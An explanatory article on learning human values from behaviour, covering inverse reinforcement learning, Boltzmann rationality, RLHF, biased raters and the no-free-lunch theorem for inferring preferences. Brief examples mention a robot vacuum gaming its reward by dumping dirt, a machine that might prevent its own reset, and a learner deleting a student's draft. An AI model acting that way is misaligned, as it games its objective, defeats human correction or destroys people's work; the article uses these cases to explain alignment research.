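# Human irrationality, envy and inconsistent preferences as obstacles to value alignment

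## Learning what people value from what they do

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. Many researchers doubt that designers can write those wants down well enough, and propose that the system instead learn what people value from evidence such as what they do, what they say and which of two answers they prefer. But people make mistakes, contradict themselves, wish each other harm and often do not know what they want. A system that treats their behaviour as an accurate guide to their values can end up pursuing an objective that nobody holds or that nobody should serve.

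### Why designers would rather not write the objective down

For most of the history of AI, designers gave a program a goal or a score, and the program looked for the actions that did best by it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. It suits chess, where the rules define winning, but goals are harder to specify outside games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a textbook case in which designers reward a robot vacuum cleaner each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over its sensor readings, but nobody knows which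 formula to use, and a simple one will often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted.

Ordinary requests also leave nearly all of a person's preferences unstated. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell points out that a person who asks for coffee means only that coffee would, on the whole, be better than no coffee. If the only petrol station within 250 miles has run out, the person would want to know that it has tea. A machine that treats the request as its whole purpose would instead cross the desert to find coffee. This is a nuisance in a weak machine, which people can reset, but Russell worries about machines capable enough to prevent the reset.

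When a system learns what people want from what they do, its designer does not have to specify those wants, but does have to specify how they lead to behaviour. A mistake in that specification can also give the system the wrong objective.

### Rewards, policies and planners

A reward function assigns every outcome or action a number for how good it is. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes the one for backgammon, where the number is zero until the game ends and then lies between −192 and +192. For someone enjoying a garden, the number might be positive for smelling a rose (though not for the hundredth time in a row) and negative for pricking a finger. Nobody keeps such numbers in their head, but researchers use a reward function to represent what a person values and ask whether the person acts as if they had one.

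A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. The planner is the decision process that turns the reward function into the policy, including any mistakes. A chess player's reward function may be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Their planner is their way of choosing moves, which involves looking a few moves ahead and overlooking some possibilities. Their policy is the move they would make in each position, but an observer sees only a sample of these moves.

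Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. A household robot that watches its owner every morning can use IRL to learn that the owner values coffee. Its designers have to ensure that it then makes coffee for the owner rather than seeking coffee for itself.

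A revealed preference is one that economists infer from a choice, such as whether someone picks a ham and cheese pizza or a bubblegum and pineapple one. A stated preference is one the person puts into words, in a survey or a request. Russell counts both as behaviour, along with inaction, commands and permissions, and would have the machine learn from all of it. The two kinds of preference can conflict, as when a person says they want to give up sugar but takes the doughnut anyway, and neither is automatically the one to believe.

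An assistance game models a person and a machine together. Both receive the person's reward. The person knows the reward function, while the machine starts with a probability for each possible one and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. In Russell's version, from his 2019 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She moves first and can make two items. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

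Left to herself, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. The robot knows only that her two prices add up to a dollar. If it assumes she is acting as though it were not there, it learns from the two staples only that she prefers staples. It then estimates a staple's worth at 75 cents on average and makes 90 of them, bringing the total to $46.92. If she makes one of each, a robot that expects her to be teaching it infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00. She gains by giving up two cents to send a clearer signal. Plain IRL doesn't allow for this because it assumes the expert isn't trying to teach the robot.

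*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this framework, starting from the premise that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. This is a strong assumption, since even in the office-supplies game the woman has to know her own prices to the cent and foresee how the robot will respond. Russell notes that researchers have since built versions for people who are imperfectly rational and for people who do not know their own preferences.

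### From choices to numbers

To get from behaviour back to rewards, the learner needs a formula for how rewards produce behaviour. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors that become rarer as the stakes grow:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the total reward they can expect if they take it and act well afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, divide the expression for each option by the sum over all the options. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random. As β rises they choose better options more often, and as it goes to infinity they always take the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify this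 formula as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for someone who on average comes within a fixed margin of the best reward. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

If a person chooses a doughnut over an apple 7 times in 10, the ratio of the two probabilities is 7/3, which under the rule equals exp(β times the difference in value). With β at 1, the difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With β at 2 it is about 0.42, and with β at 0.5 it is about 1.69. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference, so the designer has to assume β or get it from another source.

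Assuming the wrong β can distort the inference, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it does particular harm. Suppose the learner thinks the person is equally likely to value the doughnut one unit more than the apple or one unit less. Seeing the person choose the doughnut once multiplies the odds that they prefer it by exp(β). With β at 1, the learner now gives that preference a probability of 73%. With β at 5, it gives over 99%, so if the person chose the doughnut by mistake, the learner is almost certain of something false.

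Jeon and colleagues show that the same rule covers many kinds of evidence once the learner identifies the options the person chose from. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have demonstrated. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to press the button rather than leave it alone. A designer's written reward function can also count as a choice, which is the idea behind inverse reward design.

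When the options are just two answers, A and B, with rewards r_A and r_B and β set to 1, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, usually relies on it. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions and collect people's choices between pairs of its answers. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged. If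 raters pick A over B 7 times in 10, the fitted gap is 0.85, as in the doughnut example. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the part that deals with preferences.

Christiano and colleagues, who first scaled the method up to deep neural networks, had raters compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, because people sometimes err however obvious the better clip is. Under that assumption, the same 7 votes in 10 imply a gap of about 0.96, so the inferred gap depends on how people are assumed to err as well as on their votes.

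### The player who wanted to lose

Russell's standard example is a chess game in which one player makes a mistake that forces a loss. A machine that sees the move and assumes perfect play may well conclude that the player preferred to lose. On the podcast he makes the same point about Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. If Lee were perfectly rational, his losing moves would mean that he wanted to lose.

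Jeon and colleagues note that as β goes to infinity, the choice rule becomes a constraint that whatever the person chose must be worth at least as much as every other option. If a player makes a losing move when a winning one is available, and the learner assumes that the player sees where both lead, the constraint holds only if a loss is worth at least as much to the player as a win. The inference is valid, but the learner's assumption about how the player plans is wrong.

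Lowering β helps up to a point, since the losing move can then count as noise. But Boltzmann noise shrinks as the stakes rise. If a win is worth 5 units more to the player than a loss, the rule with β at 1 gives the losing move less than a 1% chance. Strong players make losing moves in the most important games of their lives because they cannot calculate far enough, and a stronger desire to win does not let them calculate further. So Russell concludes that the machine must take account of how human thinking works. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes a similar case for false beliefs and temptation, which cause regular errors that random noise does not capture. It is harder to say how far a learner can get with better models of the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational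 agents* that behaviour alone does not determine which part of it comes from the planner and which from the reward function.

### Mistakes, contradictions, envy and ignorance

Russell has for years listed ways in which real people depart from the model. In conference slides, Russell (2017) calls humans "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". The 2019 slides, under the heading "Real(ish) humans", add emotional states, behaviour organised into hierarchies of goals, preferences that depend on memory, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "two selves", and preferences that adapt to circumstances. The word "nasty" is accompanied by an instruction to zero out negative-altruism preferences, Russell's term for preferences that others be worse off, as in sadism, envy and some pride. The 2022 essay also names positional goods, whose value to their owner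 depends on having more or better than others.

Some items on the list are not failings. People differ, and a machine can learn that. Working through subgoals is sensible, but a machine that overlooks it will misread people, for example by concluding that somebody who spends an hour giving an interview dislikes trading stocks. Mistakes, contradictions, envy and ignorance are more troublesome. They distort the inference at different points, yet any of them could produce the same behaviour, such as the seven doughnuts in ten.

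Suppose the person has sworn off sugar but keeps giving in, or wrongly believes that the doughnuts are sugar-free. Either way, they have failed by their own standards, because the planner selected actions that didn't get them what they wanted. A learner with a better model of the planner could in principle infer what that was.

A person might instead choose the doughnut over the apple, the apple over a yoghurt and the yoghurt over the doughnut, each 70% of the time. No assignment of one fixed value to each food can reproduce that pattern. Unless one of the three preferences is a mistake, the learner has no single ranking to recover.

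A learner can correctly infer what an envious person wants. Someone takes the last doughnut because a colleague was looking forward to it, would do the same tomorrow, and on reflection has no regrets. Their preferences are consistent and they pursue them competently. The learner's 0.85 is then accurate, and it includes the value this person places on the colleague's disappointment. A better model of human error would only make the machine better at spiting the colleague. Whether the machine should serve that part of the preference at all is a moral question.

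The slides do not list ignorance separately, but Russell discusses it on the podcast using durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried it and does not know whether he would like it. A person who has tasted neither the doughnut nor the apple might take the doughnut 7 times in 10 because it was usually nearer, and the formula would still return 0.85. In the basic assistance game the person "knows" the reward function, which Russell means in the sense that people know the sounds of "cat" and "cut", because they can tell them apart without being able to write down the rule. This kind of knowledge includes wants that people act on and cannot put into words, but not Russell's preference about durian, which he would have to taste first, and still less the answer to a question on which a person has no preference until somebody asks.

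## Systematic mistakes and how a learner can allow for them

A person who has sworn off sugar but eats a doughnut anyway acts irrationally by their own standards. The same choice isn't irrational for someone who likes doughnuts, knows what is in them and doesn't want to stop, even if their doctor disapproves. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) formalizes this idea by defining a planner as irrational if, for at least one reward function, it produces a policy that earns less reward than the best policy would.

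### Noise, bias and their causes

Some mistakes are noise. The person gets distracted or reaches for the wrong plate, and over many mornings these slips follow no pattern beyond the one in the Boltzmann formula. But a bias pushes the choice in the same direction whenever the same situation recurs.

Biases can come from false beliefs, limited (or bounded) computation, or weakness of will, among other causes. A chess player who can't calculate far enough ahead has limited computation. A person with a weak will knows the facts and has worked out what follows from them, but gives in anyway. The right help depends on the cause. A label will correct a false belief about sugar, and a planning aid may make up for limited computation, but someone who keeps giving in to doughnuts may do better if the doughnuts are out of sight.

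Passing emotions are harder to classify because they can act as either random noise or systematic error. If a bad mood strikes at random, its effects average out over a few weeks. But if the person visits the bakery only when they are upset, the mood affects every choice the learner sees there.

### Why more data does not remove a bias

Suppose the person values the apple one unit more than the doughnut. The learner again starts out thinking that a one-unit preference for either is equally likely. With β at 1, each doughnut the person chooses multiplies the learner's odds of a doughnut preference by e, about 2.7, and each apple divides them by e.

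If the person's only failing is Boltzmann noise, they take the doughnut about 27 times in 100. Apples then lead by 46 choices, and the learner correctly infers that the person prefers apples, with odds of e^46 to 1 (about 10^20 to 1).

Now suppose the sight of a doughnut adds a temptation worth two units, which the person feels and regrets every time. They take the doughnut about 73 times in 100. Doughnuts lead by 46 choices, and the learner reaches the same enormous odds in favour of the wrong answer.

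Watching the person for longer doesn't remove the bias that temptation introduces, because temptation changes how often the person actually takes doughnuts. More observations only reduce the chance error in the measured frequency, from about 14 percentage points after 10 choices to 1.4 after 1,000. Checking the learner's predictions doesn't reveal the bias either, because the person keeps taking doughnuts 73 times in 100, as the learner predicts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* makes this point with a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model can predict the smoking well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

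### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes closer

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes the typical pattern of a well-studied bias about waiting. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days usually choose to wait the extra day, but some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future by a constant factor γ per period, so a reward r after d periods is worth r·γ^d now. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind merely because time has passed. Given a choice between a reward of 10 after one period and 15 after three, they wait for the 15 if 15γ³ exceeds 10γ, or when γ is above about 0.82. Delaying both rewards by five more periods multiplies both values by γ⁵, so their choice stays the same.

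Hyperbolic discounting fits the reversal better. Its formula is

V = r / (1 + kd)

where V is the value the person now places on the reward and k sets how steeply they discount. Take k as 1. The 10 after one period is worth 10/2 = 5, and the 15 after three periods is worth 15/4 = 3.75, so the person takes the 10. Five periods earlier, the 10 was worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the 15 was worth 15/9, or 1.67, so the person planned to wait. The two are level, at 2.5 each, when the smaller reward is three periods away and the larger one five. After that the smaller one pulls ahead.

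Suppose a learner does not know how much the person values the two rewards and assumes a constant γ of 0.9. From the early plan it infers that the smaller reward is worth less than 81% of the larger one. This is correct, since the true figure is 67%. From the late choice it infers that the smaller reward is worth more than 81%, which is false. No pair of values fits both choices, so the learner has to write one of them off as noise, and if it mostly sees people at the moment of temptation it will write off the plan. (To call the late choice the mistake is to side with the earlier self against the later one, and the formula gives no reason for doing so.)

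### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, published at the end of 2015, gave the learner a richer picture of the person. It describes someone by a bundle of properties, θ (theta): what they believe, how much they value each option, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how noisy they are. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to the whole bundle:

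P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

P(θ) is how plausible the learner finds the bundle before observing the behaviour, and P(actions | θ) is how probable the observed behaviour is given that bundle. The learner computes a probability for each bundle in a grid, so it can weigh a false belief or a strong temptation against a preference as the explanation of what someone did.

The model distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one expects their preferences to stay the same, so in the example above they set out for the 15 but take the 10 when they get near it. A sophisticated one foresees this switch and may take a longer route to the 15 that avoids the 10.

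The researchers illustrate the difference with people walking around a small grid in search of lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, since another branch was closer to where she started. Under the model, she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

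Beth takes a long detour around the doughnut shop and reaches the café, which suggests that she is sophisticated. But if her route also leads towards a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The model can allow for both explanations only because it treats her beliefs as uncertain too.

In a third case, somebody eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The richer model assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because they took the detour on the day they ate there.

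The researchers compared these inferences with those of human judges. One group of 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's walks, knowing that both had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. Another 71 people, given less background, wrote their own explanations, most of which matched a property in the model. This group and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk. In the case with three lunches, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split, but they clearly did not just count visits.

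This agreement is evidence that the model reasons about other people much as people do. It is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the judges could not observe Alice's mind directly either, and the paper lists as a priority finding a better standard than human judgment. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which errors to include.

### Learning the bias from examples

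Shah and colleagues showed how that decision could go wrong. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take. If its designers had allowed only for hyperbolic discounting, the learner might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

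Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans, instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that data alone is not enough for this. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative, so the learner could end up pursuing the negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

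Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When they knew the rewards for some tasks, they first trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards on new tasks until its output matched the person's behaviour there. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

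Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people in randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The twelve simulated people were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner, an underconfident planner, and a version of each of these six with Boltzmann noise. They scored an inferred reward function by planning perfectly with it and measuring how much of the best possible true reward the plan earned.

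| What the learner does | All twelve | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Calculates exactly, with no model of bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

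Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption. Starting from a perfect planner was essential when rewards were unknown, because the average fell to 2.6% without this step.

But the first four learners all plan with the neural network, which only approximates good planning, while the last one calculates exactly. For all five biased people without noise, the exact learner recovered more of the best possible reward (87.5% to 98.9%) than the network trained on known rewards did (81.0% to 91.8%), even though it made no allowance for their biases. In these cases, the network's approximations lost more reward than ignoring the biases did. With some of the noisy people, however, the exact learner did very badly. The researchers expected better networks to narrow the gap, so the size of the loss is specific to the networks of 2019. The need for assumptions is more lasting,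 since even the easier version of the problem requires somebody to say what the person wanted in the known tasks.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

It would be natural to expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan and colleagues expected it too, and found otherwise. They built their simulated people by altering the Bellman equation, which defines optimal planning:

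V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r + γ · V(s′)]

In words, the value of a situation s is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation s′, averaged over what might happen, if the person takes the best action. Each bias changes one part of this calculation. Boltzmann noise softens the "max", which selects the best action. Optimism inflates the probabilities P of good outcomes, and the illusion of control makes the person treat chance events as more predictable than they are. Loss aversion distorts r, and short-sightedness lowers the discount factor γ or stops the calculation after a few steps.

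In 20 small random environments, the learner knew the person's planner exactly and had to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. After observing 30 steps, it did better with an irrational person than with a rational one for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at one or more strengths of each. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses.

In a driving simulation, a learner inferred a driver's preferences better when the driver planned three steps ahead than when they planned seven. The driver wants to merge and has one of four reward functions, which give different weights to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars whichever reward function they have. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they value speed enough. On average (a geometric mean), the learner gave the true reward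 function a probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead and 25%, the same as guessing, when they planned seven.

Noise can help in a similar way. A perfectly rational person who prefers doughnuts takes one every time, whether the preference is slight or enormous. With Boltzmann noise, they take one more often the stronger the preference is, so a learner that knows β can infer the preference's strength from their choices. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases a learner can infer nothing about the reward function from rational behaviour but can identify it completely from Boltzmann behaviour.

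The researchers even suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This seems far from practical. The experiments used only simulated people, so the researchers knew their true reward functions, and a learner needs a precise model of an irrationality to benefit from it.

### What it costs to get the errors wrong

In the same simulations, a learner that treated biased people as merely noisy often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The learner assumes they considered both, and concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. Chan and colleagues also found that the learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed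 plain Boltzmann noise. It could even do better than with Boltzmann noise when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of a person always means a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, and any limit on the divergence, however tight, there could be a person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function exceeds half the largest possible for the reward functions under consideration.

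The proof constructs a hypothetical person of a kind that Hong and colleagues thought unlikely to exist. Suppose the demonstrations are recordings of steering, with exact angles such as 12.4 degrees. This person steers almost exactly as the model predicts, except that they would be especially likely to choose the recorded angles if they held a certain very different reward function. The divergence between the person and the model stays tiny because those angles are such a small part of everything the person might do, but they are the learner's only evidence.

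Their second theorem excludes them with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make the person less inclined to choose it: if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate cannot turn them towards vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the divergence averaged over the situations the person gets into, and c is larger when choices reveal more about the reward function. With c at 0.5 and D at 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving D halves that limit. So within this class of people, work on better models reliably pays off. The researchers tested this with simulated biases in grids and in the video game Lunar Lander, and with demonstrations from real people, and found that small divergences did not produce large reward errors. They also found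 a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

The bound guarantees a small error only when the learner's model of how a person chooses is already close to correct. The tempted doughnut eater satisfies the condition, since raising the value of apples makes them more likely to take one. But a learner that leaves out a two-unit temptation has a badly wrong model of how they choose, so the bound allows a correspondingly large error.

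Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models do no harm. One of their tests counts two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They proved that a wrong model is harmless by this test exactly when the person behaves as the assumed model would under an equivalent reward function. A wrong β passes, because someone with a β of 2 chooses just as someone with a β of 1 would if all their rewards were doubled, and doubling every reward doesn't change how policies are ranked. This result assumes unlimited data. With only a few choices, a β that is too high still makes the learner overconfident. The tempted doughnut eater fails the test because they behave like a noisy chooser who values the doughnut more than the apple.

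*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper by the same researchers (Skalse and Abate, 2024), deals with misspecifications of limited size. It concludes that even very mild ones can lead to very large errors in the reward function that IRL infers. Hong and colleagues had already shown that this can happen in principle. Their more hopeful result depends on people satisfying the log-concavity condition, so a designer who relies on that result needs some reason to think that the people in question do.

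### Raters who misjudge the system

Most of this work concerned demonstrations in small simulated worlds. In RLHF, people compare outputs instead, and their errors are in judging rather than acting. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies one source of these errors, the rater's beliefs about what the system can do.

A rater might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff edge and the other on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but disastrous if it drifts. A rater who trusts a clumsy car may choose the cliff road, and training on that choice will send the car over the edge. A rater who distrusts a capable car will teach it to waste time on the inland road.

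In their model, the rater scores each action by how much better it is than the system's usual behaviour, assuming that the system carries on afterwards in the way the rater imagines. They proved that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, compared with the most useful belief the rater could hold, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can reduce expected reward by up to 10. The proof covers a simplified case with noiseless preferences and a separate decision for each situation.

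They then simulated agents crossing a small grid that had a goal and some cliffs. Each agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and a simulated rater had a belief about that fraction. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 when the rater knew this, but only 3.47 when the rater thought half its moves were random. An agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.36 when the rater knew this and −8.45 when the rater thought it never did. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time earned more when the rater thought it never did (3.11) than when the rater was right (1.47).

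To see whether real raters behave this way, they recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138, after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everybody then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who saw the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

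This shows that raters' beliefs can influence their preferences, at least when someone deliberately pushes those beliefs in opposite directions. A standard reward model cannot represent this influence, so it would record the extra caution as something people value. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical samples of the system's current behaviour before they judge it. They warn that a developer could misuse this technique by choosing flattering samples.

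### Adjusting β within a set of answers

People also overlook things. When somebody shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, they may keep it upright and away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. With a single β, the learner treats this as evidence that the distance doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, gave every feature of the task its own β, which drops to zero for features that the person ignored. Their robot discards what it inferred from the demonstrations about a neglected feature. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in that feature, and can tell them what to look at.

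In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved the inferred reward function. The researchers had told participants what to aim for and told the learner which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study tested the questioning but not whether the learner could identify the neglected feature. When the simulated demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first but later did harm, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant in the study was likewise unsure how much priority to give the highlighted feature.

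Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, varied β from one recorded preference to the next. A separate language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ is now the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

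Suppose four raters compare the same two answers, and three choose the one that commits a fallacy. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the fallacious answer ln 3, or about 1.10, higher. Now suppose the judge assigns a D of 0.9 to those three votes and 0.1 to the fourth, with k at 10 and θ at 0.5. The three votes each get a β of about 0.02, and the fourth gets about 0.98. The reward model then scores the sound answer about 3.6 higher, because the judge's lower D for the fourth vote gives it more weight than the other three combined.

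The researchers used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. A famous example is the Linda problem, which describes a woman with a history of political activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second answer, which cannot be more probable because everyone it describes is also a bank teller. The researchers created the preferences themselves instead of asking people to rate answers, and they made the biased answer win three times out of four.

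On the larger collection, of about 29,000 cases, the small language model Mistral 7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training. This rose to 67.6% after training with the variable β but fell to about 1.8% with a fixed β, because training pushes a model towards whichever answer scores higher, and biased answers score higher when they win three times as often. Changing the fixed value between 0.1 and 1 made hardly any difference, as one would expect if changing β equally for every answer only rescales the rewards. When biased and unbiased answers won equally often, the model gave the unbiased answer 82.7% of the time with the variable β and 47.9% with a fixed one. When biased answers won five times as often, the figures were 53.5% and 1.8%.

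These gains depend on how well the judge recognises a bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those types. It then picked out the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. The share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but at most one point higher for the four on which it was close to guessing.

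Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is strongest for questions like the Linda problem, where probability theory shows which answer is wrong. But when a rater prefers the more flattering of two replies, the model has no such rule for deciding whether the rater made a mistake or just likes flattery.

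## Telling a mistake from an unusual preference

Watching the rater for longer won't by itself show whether they really like flattery. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of watching can settle such a question without an assumption about how people plan or what they want.

### Three people who always take the cake

Suppose somebody takes the cake whenever there is cake to take. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π:

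p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person's policy if together they produce it. The learner has to find the right pair. In the easiest case, it already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds to every action, so it can predict everything the person does.

They then describe three pairs that fit any policy whatever. Applied to the cake, these give three very different people.

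| Person | Reward for taking the cake | Reward for leaving it | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards |
| Perverse cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |

Three people all take a cake, and all fetch a ladder if somebody moves it to the top shelf. The first loves cake and acts to get it. The second hates cake but defeats their own wishes as thoroughly as the first satisfies theirs. The third has no preferences and follows a habit that covers every situation. Although they behave identically, a helpful machine should bake for the first and hide the cake from the second, and there is nothing it could do that the third would prefer.

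### The no-free-lunch theorem

For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. So the person who takes the cake might love cake, hate it, or care only about something unrelated.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward function. Together, the two halves mean that behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, and can rule out a planner only if that planner could never have produced the behaviour. Researchers call results like this no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a method cannot succeed without assumptions.

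A learner that reasons in probabilities runs into the same difficulty. To work out how well a reward function explains the policy, it has to average over the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ over planners p of P(π | R, p) · P(p)

P(p) is the prior probability the learner assigns to each planner, and it can't be derived from the person's behaviour. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the person loving and hating cake. In either case, it assigns probability q to their choosing rationally and 1 − q to their choosing perversely. After the person takes the cake, the learner assigns probability q to their loving cake, and watching them take a thousand more doesn't change this. If the designer set q at 0.99, the learner is 99% sure that the person loves cake, but that confidence comes entirely from the designer's choice of q.

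A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can lose a lot of reward. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a machine that must either serve cake or withhold it can have a regret of at most 2, which happens when it chooses an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always serves cake, its regret is 2 with a person for whom cake is worth −1 and no cake is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its regret with that person is 1 on average, and no other policy has a better worst case.

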